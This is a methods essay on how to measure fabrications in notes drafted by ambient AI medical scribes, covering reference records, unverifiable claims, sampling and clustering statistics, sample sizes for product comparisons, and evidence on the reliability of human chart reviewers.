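There are good reasons to delete recordings. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* cites the risk of hacking, the legal risk when a transcript differs from the signed note, and privacy rules that discourage keeping more data than necessary. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* adds that recordings contain information about relatives and friends who never agreed to have it recorded.

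Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026), in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, point out that deleting the audio immediately makes it impossible to verify the transcript later. As a compromise, they propose keeping the audio under restricted access, either until the clinician has validated the transcript or for a short fixed period that allows quality checks. Only the fixed period helps much in measuring fabrications, because independent checkers usually start after the clinician has finished. Researchers can reduce the loss of privacy by choosing visits in advance, telling those patients what will happen to the audio, and keeping only those recordings.

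### Why a doctor's own note is a poor reference

Without a recording, evaluators can treat a note the doctor wrote unaided as the correct version and count the scribe's departures from it, but only if doctors' notes are close to complete and contain little that did not happen.

*How accurate is the medical record?* (Weiner, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compared 105 notes by 36 physicians with audio from hidden recorders carried by actors posing as patients. The notes contained 181 falsely documented findings and left out 455 that should have been recorded, or about 1.7 and 4.3 per note. A checker who trusted the doctor's note would therefore miss a fabrication if an AI scribe invented one of the 181, and would wrongly flag the scribe for correctly recording one of the 455. Some of the 181 may have come from silent examinations that the recorder missed, but that would not explain the 455 omissions.

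Doctors are especially likely to leave out what patients bring up. In the 2024 study of 49 visits by Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues, only 15 notes fully covered the medical issues the patient had raised. Checked against the doctors' notes, an AI scribe that recorded those issues correctly would look less accurate than one that left them out.

Hrisos and colleagues report how often medical records match what clinicians did. Sensitivity here is the share of performed actions that appear in the record, and specificity is the share of actions not performed that are absent from it. In one British study that compared records with audio from general practice, sensitivity was 31% and specificity 99% for smoking advice, 29% and 100% for alcohol advice, and 83% and 93% for blood pressure checks. In a much larger American study of many outpatient services, median sensitivity was 60% and median specificity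 was 90%.

A checker who judged AI-drafted notes against such records would flag many true claims as fabrications. Suppose 100 notes by an AI scribe each say that the doctor gave smoking advice, and 5 of those claims are fabricated. Based on these figures, the doctor's own records would omit the advice in 69% of the 95 genuine cases, or about 66, and in nearly all of the 5 fabricated ones. The checker would then flag about 70% of the claims, when the true fabrication rate is 5%.

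(The calculation assumes that the scribe is no more likely to record advice that the doctor also wrote down. If it is, the checker would flag fewer sound claims.)

An audio recording can also miss things the doctor did. In the British study, some blood pressure checks were in the medical record but not on the tape, and Hrisos and colleagues accept that the record was right. The doctor had presumably taken the reading without mentioning it. Because the researchers treated the audio as the truth, they counted these correct entries as false, and the resulting specificity made the record look less accurate than it was.

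The same doubt applies to the study by Berdahl and colleagues, in which observers confirmed 53.2% of the examination entries they could check and audio confirmed 38.5% of the entries about symptoms. If the observers missed many examinations, the examination entries were more accurate than the 53.2% figure suggests. Ten of the 12 observers were undergraduates with about four hours of training, who would not recognise some of the examinations a physician can do at a glance. The doctors also sometimes saw patients without an observer. A senior doctor signed the final notes and could have added findings from a separate examination.

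Several features of the study make it less likely that the observers missed a lot. All of them scored above 97% on a video test, and pairs who watched the same examination agreed 96.8% of the time. Agreement alone is weak evidence, because two students with the same training could miss the same things. The pattern of unconfirmed entries is more persuasive. When patients came with ear, nose or throat complaints, observers confirmed all eight of the ear, nose and throat examinations in the notes. When patients came with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of the 33 ear, nose and throat examinations in the notes. The observers could evidently recognise these examinations, so the most likely explanation is that many of the 27 never happened. However, eight cases is a small sample, and a quick look in the throat may be easier to miss than a careful one.

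The doctors also had an incentive to behave well, since they knew someone was watching. They did not know the researchers would compare their notes with their actions. Three of the original 12 withdrew after learning the study's purpose, citing privacy concerns.

Hrisos and colleagues viewed records more favorably, concluding that they could be a reasonable guide to physical examinations, laboratory tests and drug doses, though not to advice. But the studies they reviewed date from 1975 to 2004, mostly before electronic templates could fill in a normal examination with one click. Older records may have mainly left things out, while newer ones also include things that did not happen. A checker who relies on a modern doctor's note may therefore flag accurate claims and pass fabrications.

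Some scribes receive parts of the chart as it stood before the visit, such as the patient's age or medication list, so checkers need to see those parts too. The chart can also help them check claims about the past. If a note lists osteoporosis, its absence from both the recording and the chart is much stronger evidence of a fabrication than its absence from either one alone.

The chart alone is a poor reference for checking a note about a new visit, because patients come with new problems. The chart may also be wrong. Treloar and colleagues warn that copying and pasting can carry false or outdated information from one day's note to the next. If the chart still listed a drug that a patient said she had stopped, a scribe that correctly recorded her statement would contradict the chart.

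### What clinicians and patients remember

The clinician who conducted the visit has information that no recording contains. They may be the only person who knows whether a silent examination took place, or which diagnosis they had in mind. Asking them is also quick. When Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians to judge drafts from their own visits, the survey took a median of 38 seconds. The physicians judged 356 of the 7,545 drafts in the trial, a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, and a quarter of the judgments came after more than 21 hours.

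The doctor's memory works well for catching striking mistakes. One draft told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the doctor's plan, and a doctor would probably notice that even the next day. Memory works less well for routine details, so the fabrications that are easiest to miss are those that resemble the doctor's usual practice. A doctor who asks most patients about fever may accept "denies fever" without remembering whether they asked this time.

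Physicians may also forget something the patient said and report a true statement as a hallucination. One physician in the study reported a history of osteoporosis that had no supporting evidence, but the patient might have mentioned it in passing while the physician was typing. Only a recording could settle that. Physicians reported hallucinations in 11.5% of drafts, and the true rate could be higher or lower. It is more likely higher, because a physician can overlook any plausible invention, whereas this kind of false report happens only when a forgotten remark is in the note and the physician thinks it is wrong. Taylor and colleagues did not compare the physicians' judgments with recordings, so the size of either error is unknown. They suggest that future studies have several reviewers check notes against transcripts.

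The answer to their question about omissions depends even more on the individual doctor. They asked whether the draft left out anything the physician would have included if writing the note without AI. Two doctors who remember a visit identically could answer differently because they prefer notes of different lengths.

Earlier research gives little reason to trust clinicians' memories. Hrisos and colleagues judged that the evidence on their accuracy was inconclusive. In one study, clinicians tended to report more smoking counselling than the audio contained. In another, they reported assessing symptoms and signs more often than the video showed, though they may have made some of those assessments without speaking.

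Patients can check other claims, such as which drugs they take at home, but their memories of what the doctor did are also unreliable. In the British study of general practice, patients reported 74% of the smoking advice on the tapes, and 94% of those who had received none said so. If researchers asked patients about the same 100 claims of smoking advice, 5 of them invented, patients would deny about 25 real claims and about 5 invented ones, so only about one in six denials would identify a fabrication. Another study in the review found that recall became much less dependable as time passed. A patient's denial is a good reason to look for other evidence, but it is rarely enough to call a claim fabricated.

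### Scripted visits

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by staging the visit. They decide in advance what the patient will say, including facts they expect a scribe to get wrong, and then check whether the note matches. A script can reveal errors that can't be detected from an ordinary recording. For example, Rabotin and colleagues knew what the patient meant in Spanish because they had written the lines, and they knew exactly which words the interpreter would change.

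Actors do not follow scripts perfectly. A checker who used only the script would flag a true detail that an actor had added, and would pass a claim based on a line that the actor had forgotten to say. The usual remedy is to record the performance and correct the script to match. *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* took a similar approach, deriving its scoring list from transcripts and the original storyboard.

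Even then, people make mistakes when they write the answer key. In the smart-glasses experiment, one pharmacist recorded the correct answers and a second reviewed them. The second questioned 45 of the 2,160 answers, and a third reviewer changed 11. That is only 0.5%, but the scribe made just 46 errors with video, so leaving the 11 answers uncorrected could have changed its apparent error rate by up to a quarter.

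A script also controls only one side of a visit if the doctor is real. The actors in the 2020 study by Weiner, Wang and colleagues knew their own symptoms but needed hidden recorders to establish what the doctors had asked. Doctors who don't know that a patient is an actor behave as they would with any other patient, which is a strong advantage over an open simulation. In three of the reports that Hrisos and colleagues reviewed, doctors recognised only about 3% of such actors.

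The main weakness of scripted visits is that they cover few situations. Rabotin and colleagues used five scenarios, and Weiner, Wang and colleagues used four. So few scripts can't capture all the ways real patients interrupt, contradict themselves or bring relatives who answer for them. A scripted study can show that a scribe makes a certain kind of error, and it can compare two products on identical visits. But its error rate applies only to its scripts, and the rate in a working clinic may be higher or lower.

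### Matching the record to the question

The right record depends on what the rate is meant to describe. To find out whether a language model adds content, researchers need the exact transcript and chart data that it received. To find out whether the note contains statements that nobody made, they need the full audio and someone who understands every language spoken. To check statements about the examination, they need video or an observer, preferably with the clinician's own account from the same day. Even a perfect recording is not enough to find out whether a claim is true of the patient, which requires planted facts or independent evidence such as test results.

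Most notes contain several kinds of claim, and one record can rarely be used to check them all. A record is useful for checking a claim only if it would look different had the claim been fabricated. A complete audio recording can usually be used to check "denies chest pain", because the question or the answer would be missing if the claim were fabricated. The same recording can't be used to check "lungs clear", because it would be no different if that claim were fabricated, so the claim should get a separate label, "unverifiable".

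Berdahl and colleagues used a rule of this kind for examinations. They treated "lungs clear to auscultation" as checkable because it implies that the doctor used a stethoscope, which an observer can see, and "respirations unlabored" as uncheckable because it implies no visible action. Whether a claim is checkable also depends on the record, since neither phrase could be checked against an audio recording. Even an observer who sees the stethoscope can confirm only that the doctor listened, not that the lungs were clear.

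Misrai and colleagues recommend a similar label for audits of clinicians' decisions. Reviewers could answer "indeterminate" when a transcript contains too little information, so that a doctor's silence does not automatically count as a failure.

Checkers could misuse the "unverifiable" label to avoid difficult decisions, and a vendor could use it to hide fabrications. Researchers can guard against this by deciding before they read the notes which kinds of claim are unverifiable, as Berdahl and colleagues did. They should also keep the label separate from "unsure", which describes a checker who has the evidence but can't decide. Finally, they should use any other facts they have about the visit. For example, if the visit was a telephone call, an examination finding in the note is a fabrication, even though the audio alone might not reveal it.

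How checkers treat unverifiable claims can change the result more than anything else they do. Suppose they compare 1,000 claims from AI-drafted notes with audio. They find support for 860, label 20 as fabrications and label 120, mostly examination findings, as unverifiable. The table shows the rate under each treatment, next to the same calculation for the doctors' notes in the study by Berdahl and colleagues. Those notes had 1,701 examination entries, one for each body system. Observers confirmed 760 and could not confirm 669. The other 272 contained nothing they could check.

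| Unverifiable entries | Hypothetical audit: fabrications | Berdahl and colleagues: unconfirmed examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as false | 140 / 1,000 = 14.0% | 941 / 1,701 = 55.3% |
| Treated as true | 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% | 669 / 1,701 = 39.3% |
| Excluded | 20 / 880 = 2.3% | 669 / 1,429 = 46.8% |

In the hypothetical audit, the highest rate is seven times the lowest, although both come from the same labels. If the checkers are right about the 880 claims they could check, the true rate is between 2% and 14%. Excluding the unverifiable claims gives a single figure, but using it for the whole set of notes assumes that fabrications are as common among those claims as among the rest.

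That assumption is doubtful for examination findings. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* uses the term "hallucinated compliance" for standard note sections that describe things nobody discussed or performed. If a scribe tends to add normal examination findings because most notes have them, its fabrications will be concentrated among the claims that audio can't confirm or refute.

A second record for some of the visits can narrow the range. Suppose the researchers had also filmed a random sample of visits, and the films covered 60 of the 120 unverifiable claims. If the films showed that no examination took place for 6 of the 60, the best estimate for all 120 would be 12 fabrications. Adding the original 20 gives 32 in 1,000, or 3.2%. The estimate would still miss any findings that the scribe invented for examinations that did take place.

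## Sampling visits and notes

A fabrication rate describes a particular set of notes, such as every draft one product generated at one hospital in March. Researchers should define that set before sampling from it, because the easiest notes to get are rarely typical of it. Those notes tend to come from visits with clear recordings, enthusiastic doctors and patients who speak English, and each of these factors can change the measured rate.

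### Which visits enter the sample

Simulated visits are the easiest to obtain. *Evaluating Ambient Clinical Scribes in India* (Jaiswal, Shailya and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 collections of patient-clinician conversations. Only one consists of recordings from real clinics, and it is not public. The paper contrasts the typical simulation, with two people speaking English, with outpatient clinics in India, where a visit lasts about two minutes, speakers switch languages mid-sentence, relatives answer for the patient and staff interrupt. A fabrication rate measured on simulated visits may be too high or too low for such a clinic, because a short visit produces a short note with fewer chances for error, but noise and extra voices probably make each claim less reliable. Results also vary between simulations. In the study by Fox and colleagues, 13.5% to 43.4% of notes had a failure, depending on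 the source of the visits.

Background noise does the most harm when it contains speech. When Jiang and colleagues added background voices to their simulated consultations at the lowest of three volumes, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 13.6% to 66.9%. In one transcript, a patient with an aching ankle appeared to say "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. Researchers who discard poor recordings therefore remove the visits in which a scribe is most likely to fail.

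UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) summarises a Veterans Health Administration test of 11 AI scribes on five simulated visits. According to Federal Practitioner, the scribes fell furthest behind human note-takers in the visits with background noise or masks. But only one visit had noise and only one had masks, so the medical problem in those visits could explain part of the gap. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by using the same conversations with and without noise.

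Most published evaluations cover English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, as *Beyond Time Saved* (2026) points out. In *Ambient scribe in general practice*, summaries were worse for patients who switched languages during the consultation. Accent may matter less: *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries* tested five scripted consultations in every pairing of seven accents and found no significant difference in errors. However, the scribe recognised far fewer words from speakers with one kind of speech impairment.

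In real clinics, doctors usually decide when to turn the scribe on. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors at Stanford used it in 18.2% of 10,344 encounters. The patients in those encounters were younger and less seriously ill, and 30% of them saw the doctor by video, compared with 10.2% of the rest. Simpler cases probably lower the fabrication rate, but video visits give a scribe more opportunity to invent a physical examination. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a randomised trial at UCLA in which doctors used their assigned scribes in only 30% to 34% of visits.

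This selection does no harm if the rate is meant to describe only the notes that scribes currently draft, but it becomes a problem when a hospital uses the rate to predict what will happen if every doctor has to use a scribe.

Patients' refusals exclude far fewer visits. HTN's *Oxford University Hospitals shares evaluation of ambient voice pilots* (2026) reports that 99.7% of patients consented in a pilot of four products in Oxford. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* cites a refusal rate below 0.5% at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system. At that rate, including the refused visits could change the share of affected notes by at most half a percentage point. But refusals might rise if patients found it easier to say no. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes*, 18.9% of 2,202 patients surveyed after a visit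 with a scribe did not want the doctor to use it next time. Patients may also consent to the scribe but not to an auditor keeping the recording, so an audit should count both kinds of refusal.

Reviewers' workloads also affect the sample. Taylor and colleagues asked each of their 31 volunteer physicians to judge 20 drafts, but received only 356 of the 620 judgments requested, with a median of 11 per physician. The physicians had produced from 10 to 809 drafts each, so the 11.5% hallucination rate is closer to an average over physicians than an average over notes. If hallucinations were more or less common in the heaviest users' drafts, the rate for all 7,545 drafts would differ from 11.5%.

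Drafts can also drop out of an analysis because they are bad. In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a small palliative care study, two residents graded 19 drafts. They gave up on two that needed more than an hour of editing, and the comparison of documentation times excluded those drafts.

### Drafts, signed notes and software versions

According to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some clinicians use the scribe only for the sections they consider reliable. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, individual physicians changed between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words on average, so the fabrication rate in signed notes depends heavily on whose notes are in the sample. The cleanest comparison of drafts and signed notes uses both versions from the same visit.

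Even paired notes can mislead if researchers choose them because they were edited. Guo and colleagues drew 200 pairs from 73 clinicians and included only notes with edited sections. This suited their aim of classifying edits, but a fabrication rate from the same sample would exclude every draft that a clinician had signed without editing. The sample also contained 149 sections on the history of the illness and only 18 on the physical examination, so it could provide little evidence about invented examinations.

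Vendors update their products, often without telling users. Fox and colleagues collected 121 of their 565 notes in June 2026 and the rest in August, and none of the three products provided a version number. Taylor and colleagues, whose drafts date from July and August 2024, warn that performance may drift. Auditors should record the date of every draft and spread the sample over the whole study period. They can check whether an update changed the fabrication rate by running the same recordings through the product before and after the update.

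### When a sample contains no fabrications

Suppose checkers read 400 randomly chosen notes and find no fabrications. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share *p* of all notes contain a fabrication, the chance of finding none in *n* independent notes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*

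For 400 notes, the limit is 3 / 400, or 0.75%. At that rate, a health system that used scribes in 2.5 million visits could have almost 19,000 notes with fabrications.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug safety researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask first how thoroughly anyone looked for those effects. The same question applies to notes, because if the checkers catch only half of the notes with fabrications, the limit doubles to 1.5%.

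The rule is especially useful for small subgroups. In Taylor and colleagues' pilot, physicians judged 26 drafts from ear, nose and throat clinics and reported no error of any kind with a severity above 0. The rule gives an upper limit of 3 / 26, or 11.5%, so the true rate in these clinics could still be close to the 11.5% hallucination rate for the whole pilot. (The approximation is slightly too high for so few notes, and the exact limit is 10.9%.) Only three ear, nose and throat specialists took part, which further weakens the evidence.

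### Notes from the same clinician

The calculation for 400 notes assumes that they are independent, but notes from the same clinician are usually more alike than notes from different clinicians. A doctor who mumbles, works in a noisy room or rarely describes an examination aloud may get fabrications in many notes. The intra-clinician correlation, ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if notes from the same clinician are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are all the same.

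With *m* notes from each clinician, the variance of the estimated rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

If 20 clinicians contribute 20 notes each and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The 400 notes then carry about as much information as 400 / 1.95 ≈ 205 independent ones. If none of the 400 notes contained a fabrication, the upper limit would be about 1.5%, compared with 0.75% for 400 independent notes.

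The table shows how the same amount of reading can yield different amounts of information. The last column is the margin of error for a 95% interval if 10% of notes contain a fabrication.

| Clinicians | Notes from each | Design effect (ρ = 0.05) | Equivalent independent notes | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1.15 | 348 | ± 3.2 points |
| 40 | 10 | 1.45 | 276 | ± 3.5 points |
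| 20 | 20 | 1.95 | 205 | ± 4.1 points |
| 5 | 80 | 4.95 | 81 | ± 6.5 points |

Adding clinicians therefore helps more than adding notes from the same clinicians. At this correlation, 20 clinicians provide at most as much information as 400 independent notes, even if each clinician contributes thousands.

Whether a correlation of 0.05 is realistic depends on what is being measured. Knox and Chondros (2004), in *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters*, calculated correlations from 1,047 Australian general practitioners who each recorded 100 encounters. The values were between 0.005 and 0.059 for the kinds of medical problem the doctors managed, and between 0.028 and 0.056 for treatments. They were much higher for some other characteristics, including 0.451 for whether patients spoke a language other than English at home. Preiksaitis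 and colleagues found 0.39 for the time emergency doctors spent on documentation. At that correlation, the 400 notes would provide only as much information as 48 independent notes.

None of these figures measures fabrications. A value of 0.05 is reasonable for planning, but the correlation could be much higher if a scribe performs poorly in certain languages and a few doctors see most of the patients who speak them. One unusual doctor can also change the estimate substantially. In the Australian data, a single practitioner managed blood-related problems in more than half of encounters, and removing that practitioner cut the correlation for those problems from 0.027 to 0.011. Researchers should estimate the correlation from a pilot and report it so that others can plan their samples.

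### Resampling whole visits or clinicians

After the review, researchers can use a cluster bootstrap to estimate from the data how much clustering widens the interval. They randomly draw the same number of clinicians as in the original sample, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. Each time a clinician is drawn, all of that clinician's notes are included. The researchers calculate the rate, repeat the process perhaps 10,000 times, and use the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Drawing individual notes instead would break up the clusters and usually make the interval too narrow.

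Fox and colleagues resampled whole consultations because several notes came from each. Their interval for the share of notes with a failure was 27.0% to 35.6%, slightly wider than the 27.6% to 35.3% they got by treating notes as independent. Clustering mattered much more for the share of suspected errors that checking confirmed. Ignoring it would have halved the width of that interval, from 8.9% to 12.1% down to 9.7% to 11.3%.

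The correlation within consultations was probably similar in both cases, since the widths imply a value of roughly 0.08 each time. The design effect grows with the number of items in a cluster, and each consultation supplied about 4 notes but about 42 suspected errors. The same applies to a rate per claim, since one note can contain dozens of claims.

If each clinician contributes several visits, researchers should resample clinicians rather than visits, because resampling visits ignores how similar one clinician's visits tend to be. This method becomes unreliable with only a handful of clinicians. It also fails if the sample has no fabrications, because every resample then gives zero. The rule of three works better in that case. The interval also leaves out uncertainty about the checker's own error rates unless researchers add it separately.

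### Oversampling suspicious notes

When fabrications are rare, checkers spend most of their time on sound notes. They can find more fabrications by concentrating on suspicious notes, such as notes of telephone calls that include an examination section. They then have to weight the results to estimate the overall rate.

Suppose a clinic has 10,000 notes, and a quick screen marks 1,000 of them as suspicious. Checkers read a random 200 from each group:

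| Group | Notes in the clinic | Notes read | With a fabrication | Each note read stands for | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 5 notes | 300 |
| Other | 9,000 | 200 | 4 | 45 notes | 180 |

The estimated rate is 480 out of 10,000, or 4.8%. Without weights, it would be 64 out of 400, or 16%, more than three times too high.

The checkers found 64 notes with fabrications, whereas a simple random sample of 400 would be expected to contain about 19. The larger number helps greatly in studying what kinds of fabrication occur. Precision improves less, with the standard error falling from 1.07 to 0.95 percentage points, because the estimate depends heavily on the 4 fabrications in the other group. One more there would raise the estimated overall rate by 0.45 points. Reading about 107 suspicious notes and 293 others would lower the standard error to 0.86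 points. Checkers need to read some notes from the other group to estimate how many fabrications the screen misses.

Samples drawn by quota also need weights. Guo and colleagues aimed for at least two notes from every specialty, which ensures variety but gives small specialties more than their share of the sample. Fox and colleagues also stratified their sample of 115 notes for a second review.

### How many notes it takes to compare two products

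A buyer may care less about the exact rate than about which of two products is better. The usual target is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with a 5% threshold for false alarms. If the two products' rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of independent notes needed from each is approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This gives about 200 notes per product to separate a rate of 10% from one of 20%. Separating 30% from 40% takes about 350, because rates nearer 50% vary more from sample to sample. Halving the gap more than triples the number of notes needed, from about 200 for 10% against 20% to about 680 for 10% against 15%.

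These sample sizes have to be multiplied by the design effect. With 20 notes per clinician and a within-clinician correlation of 0.05, the required sample rises from 200 notes to about 390, so a trial would need roughly 20 clinicians for each product.

Running the same recorded visits through both products can reduce the number of visits needed. If the products tend to fabricate on the same visits, much of the chance variation cancels out. Suppose one product fabricates in 10% of notes, the other in 20%, and both fabricate in 7% of visits. About 120 visits would be enough, compared with about 200 if the products' errors were unrelated. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can include this correlation in its sample-size calculations.

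Published comparisons can be far smaller. The Veterans Health Administration's test, as UW Medicine describes it, used only five visits for each of 11 scribes. A scribe with no fabrications in five notes could still have a true fabrication rate of 45%. Comparing every pair of scribes would also take 55 tests, which at the 5% significance threshold would produce almost three false alarms on average if all the scribes were equally good.

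Fox and colleagues tested three products on about 141 consultations each and found failures in 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3% of notes. The 95% intervals for the two higher rates are each about 16 points wide, which is too wide to rank those two products. The 21.3% rate is clearly lower, but that product had an advantage that a larger sample would not remove, because it received written transcripts while the other two received audio.

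## What chart review research shows about human reviewers

Medical researchers have long used chart abstraction, in which trained readers go through patients' records and enter the facts they need on a form. Reviewing a sample of AI-written notes requires the same kind of repeated judgment, although an abstractor uses the record as evidence about a patient's care and an auditor of an AI scribe checks the note itself. Chart review researchers have measured how often reviewers disagree and how much that changes a rate.

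### Written rules and expert opinion

Chart reviews can use explicit criteria or implicit judgment. An explicit criterion is a written rule for one item, such as whether the patient had a temperature above 38.3°C on the day of discharge or the day before. Implicit judgment is an expert's opinion on a question such as whether better care would have prevented a death. Many studies combine the two in structured implicit review, in which experts follow guidelines but still give an opinion.

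The Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large American study of injuries caused by hospital care, reviewed records in two stages, which Leape describes in *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated* (2000). Reviewers first screened records against 18 criteria, including fever near discharge, an unplanned return to the operating room, and death. Physicians then examined the records that met at least one criterion and judged whether medical care had injured the patient.

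Physicians who review the same chart often disagree about whether medical care injured the patient. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) compared 7,533 pairs of structured implicit reviews by 127 physicians in New York State. An adverse event was an injury caused at least partly by medical care. Both physicians found an adverse event in 10% of cases, and they disagreed completely in 12.9%. They agreed most about wound infections and least about injuries from a missed diagnosis or a lack of treatment. Even after adjustment for differences between the cases, individual physicians found at least slight evidence of an adverse event in anywhere from 9.9% to 43.7% of cases. Two audits of the same records could therefore report rates that differ fourfold because different physicians reviewed them.

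Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, had a Dutch hospital committee review the records of 50 deceased patients a second time. The committee found 25 adverse events in the first round and 28 in the second, with 22 in common (kappa 0.64). Kappa for whether an event was preventable was only 0.32, and it was 0.03 when a different doctor had examined the record the second time, though that last figure comes from only about 11 cases.

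Klein and colleagues blame the lack of a clear definition. The committee's definition called an event preventable if, in retrospect, certain measures could have prevented it, but each reviewer had to decide what "could" meant. A written definition makes an item explicit only if it tells reviewers what evidence to look for.

In explicit review, reviewers may miss anything the rules don't mention. If a checklist for AI notes covers only drugs, allergies and diagnoses, a reviewer who follows it may miss an invented conversation about the risks of surgery.

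### The recommended procedure

*Chart reviews in emergency medicine research* (Gilbert et al., 1996) examined how researchers had carried out chart reviews in 244 articles published in three emergency medicine journals from 1989 to 1993. Most of the researchers defined what they were counting, but few described how they had managed the reviewers.

| Step | Share of the 244 articles that mentioned it |
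|---|---|
| Criteria for including cases | 98% |
| Definitions of the variables | 73% |
| Training for abstractors | 18% |
| Standard forms | 11% |
| Agreement between abstractors | 5% (0.4% tested it statistically) |
| Regular monitoring of abstractors | 4% |
| Keeping abstractors unaware of the hypothesis | 3% |

The 0.4% represents a single article. *Reliability of medical record abstraction by non-physicians for orthopedic research* cites a follow-up from ten years later, which found that 22% of chart reviews mentioned agreement between reviewers and 13% tested it. Reporting also depends on the field. Wu and Ashton, in *Chart review*, found that 56% of studies assessing the quality of care gave data on agreement, compared with 8% of epidemiology studies.

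The recommended procedure includes all of these steps, as well as regular meetings to resolve problems. Some have better evidence behind them than others.

**Training.** In the New York study, physicians with more experience reviewing records tended to agree more. But tests at the end of training are often too easy. In *Extended-release Injectable Buprenorphine Initiation in the Emergency Department*, for example, research assistants practised on five records at a time and had to retrain until they made no mistakes. An assistant who makes a mistake in one record out of ten would have a 59% chance of passing on the first attempt.

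**Definitions and forms.** The low agreement about preventability is good evidence that reviewers need careful definitions, as is the large effect Fox and colleagues saw when they changed a model's review instructions. The case for standard forms is mostly practical. If a form requires an answer to every item, researchers can tell whether a reviewer looked and found nothing or did not look. The buprenorphine researchers tried their form on 10 records and revised it before using it for the study.

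Reviewers who work together can develop habits that other reviewers don't share. In *Adverse Drug Events in Older Hospitalized Patients*, an expert team re-examined 25 patients' records after a year. Its kappa with its own earlier judgments was 0.74, but agreement between different reviewers was 0.24. Under the reporting standard *Standard Elements in Studies of Adverse Events and Medical Error (SESAME)*, researchers should describe any monitoring of reviewers. In one of its examples, an expert checked that every review followed the study's definitions.

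**Blinding.** Reviewers who know a study's hypothesis may lean towards or away from it, especially when the judgment is subjective. Blinding them is not always possible. In *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions*, the abstractors needed the date of each visit, which revealed the study group. The researchers used abstractors with no role in the main trial and finished the analysis before the trial's final results were available. Auditors of AI scribes can hide product names and mix notes from several products, although reviewers may still recognise a product by its style.

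A second reviewer should repeat a sample of the work without seeing the first reviewer's answers, as LITFL's *Retrospective Studies and Chart Reviews* advises. The sample must be large enough to estimate agreement precisely. For *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico*, a nurse independently reviewed 35 records, 1% of the total, and the two sets of judgments agreed on 30 (kappa 0.59). With so few records, the underlying agreement could be anywhere from about 71% to 94%. The palliative care researchers used their effort more efficiently by choosing in advance the items that abstractors were most likely to misclassify and having two people review those.

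The Mexican researchers reported 100% agreement after discussing the five disagreements. That figure is weak evidence of reliability, because two people who talk until they agree will always reach 100%.

Hofer and colleagues (2000) tested whether discussion makes reviewers more reliable. Thirteen physicians made 741 reviews of 95 hospital records, first independently and then after discussing them in pairs. They judged whether medical care had caused a patient's abnormal laboratory result. Discussion made partners agree more with each other, raising reliability within pairs from 0.46 to 0.71. But reliability between physicians in different pairs rose only from 0.36 to 0.40.

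Klein and colleagues point out that their own committee reached 0.64 with group discussion, but the same committee did both reviews, so the figure mainly measures that committee's consistency. Discussion can still help reviewers find a line they overlooked or correct a slip. Researchers should record reviewers' independent answers before any discussion and report agreement from those.

### How many deaths do medical errors cause?

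The best-known dispute over reviewers' reliability concerns a 1999 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The report extrapolated this range from two large record reviews, the Harvard study and a later one in Utah and Colorado.

Thomas, Lipsitz and Studdert (2002) tested chart review by having three sets of reviewers independently examine each of 500 records from Utah and Colorado. Agreement between the sets (kappa) was 0.40 to 0.41 for adverse events and 0.19 to 0.23 for adverse events caused by negligence. The rates varied substantially with how many reviewers had to agree and how confident they had to be. According to California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report*, the number of deaths could range from 50% below the Institute of Medicine's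 figure to 30% above it, depending on the rule used.

The same thing can happen when three people check AI notes. The checker in the earlier example caught 80% of fabrications and left 96% of sound claims unflagged. Suppose three such checkers read the same claims, 5% of which are fabrications, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule for counting a claim as fabricated | Reported rate |
|---|---|
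| One checker working alone flags it | 7.8% |
| At least one of the three flags it | 15.9% |
| At least two of the three flag it | 4.9% |
| All three flag it | 2.6% |

The highest rate is about six times the lowest, even though only the rule differs. The majority rule comes close to 5% here because the sound claims it wrongly flags roughly offset the fabrications it misses. It could be much further off with other error rates, or with checkers who tend to make the same mistakes.

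Hayward and Hofer (2001) challenged the meaning of the estimates as well as their reliability. *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001) reports that 14 internists made 383 reviews of 111 deaths at seven Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The internists rated almost a quarter of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6% as probably or definitely preventable. After considering how long the patients would otherwise have lived and adjusting for variation between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that with optimal care only 0.5% of the patients would have lived at least three months in good cognitive health, or about one patient per 10,000 admissions.

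The drop from 6% to 0.5% reflects both a narrower question and a correction for reviewers' errors, so measurement error explains only part of the twelvefold difference.

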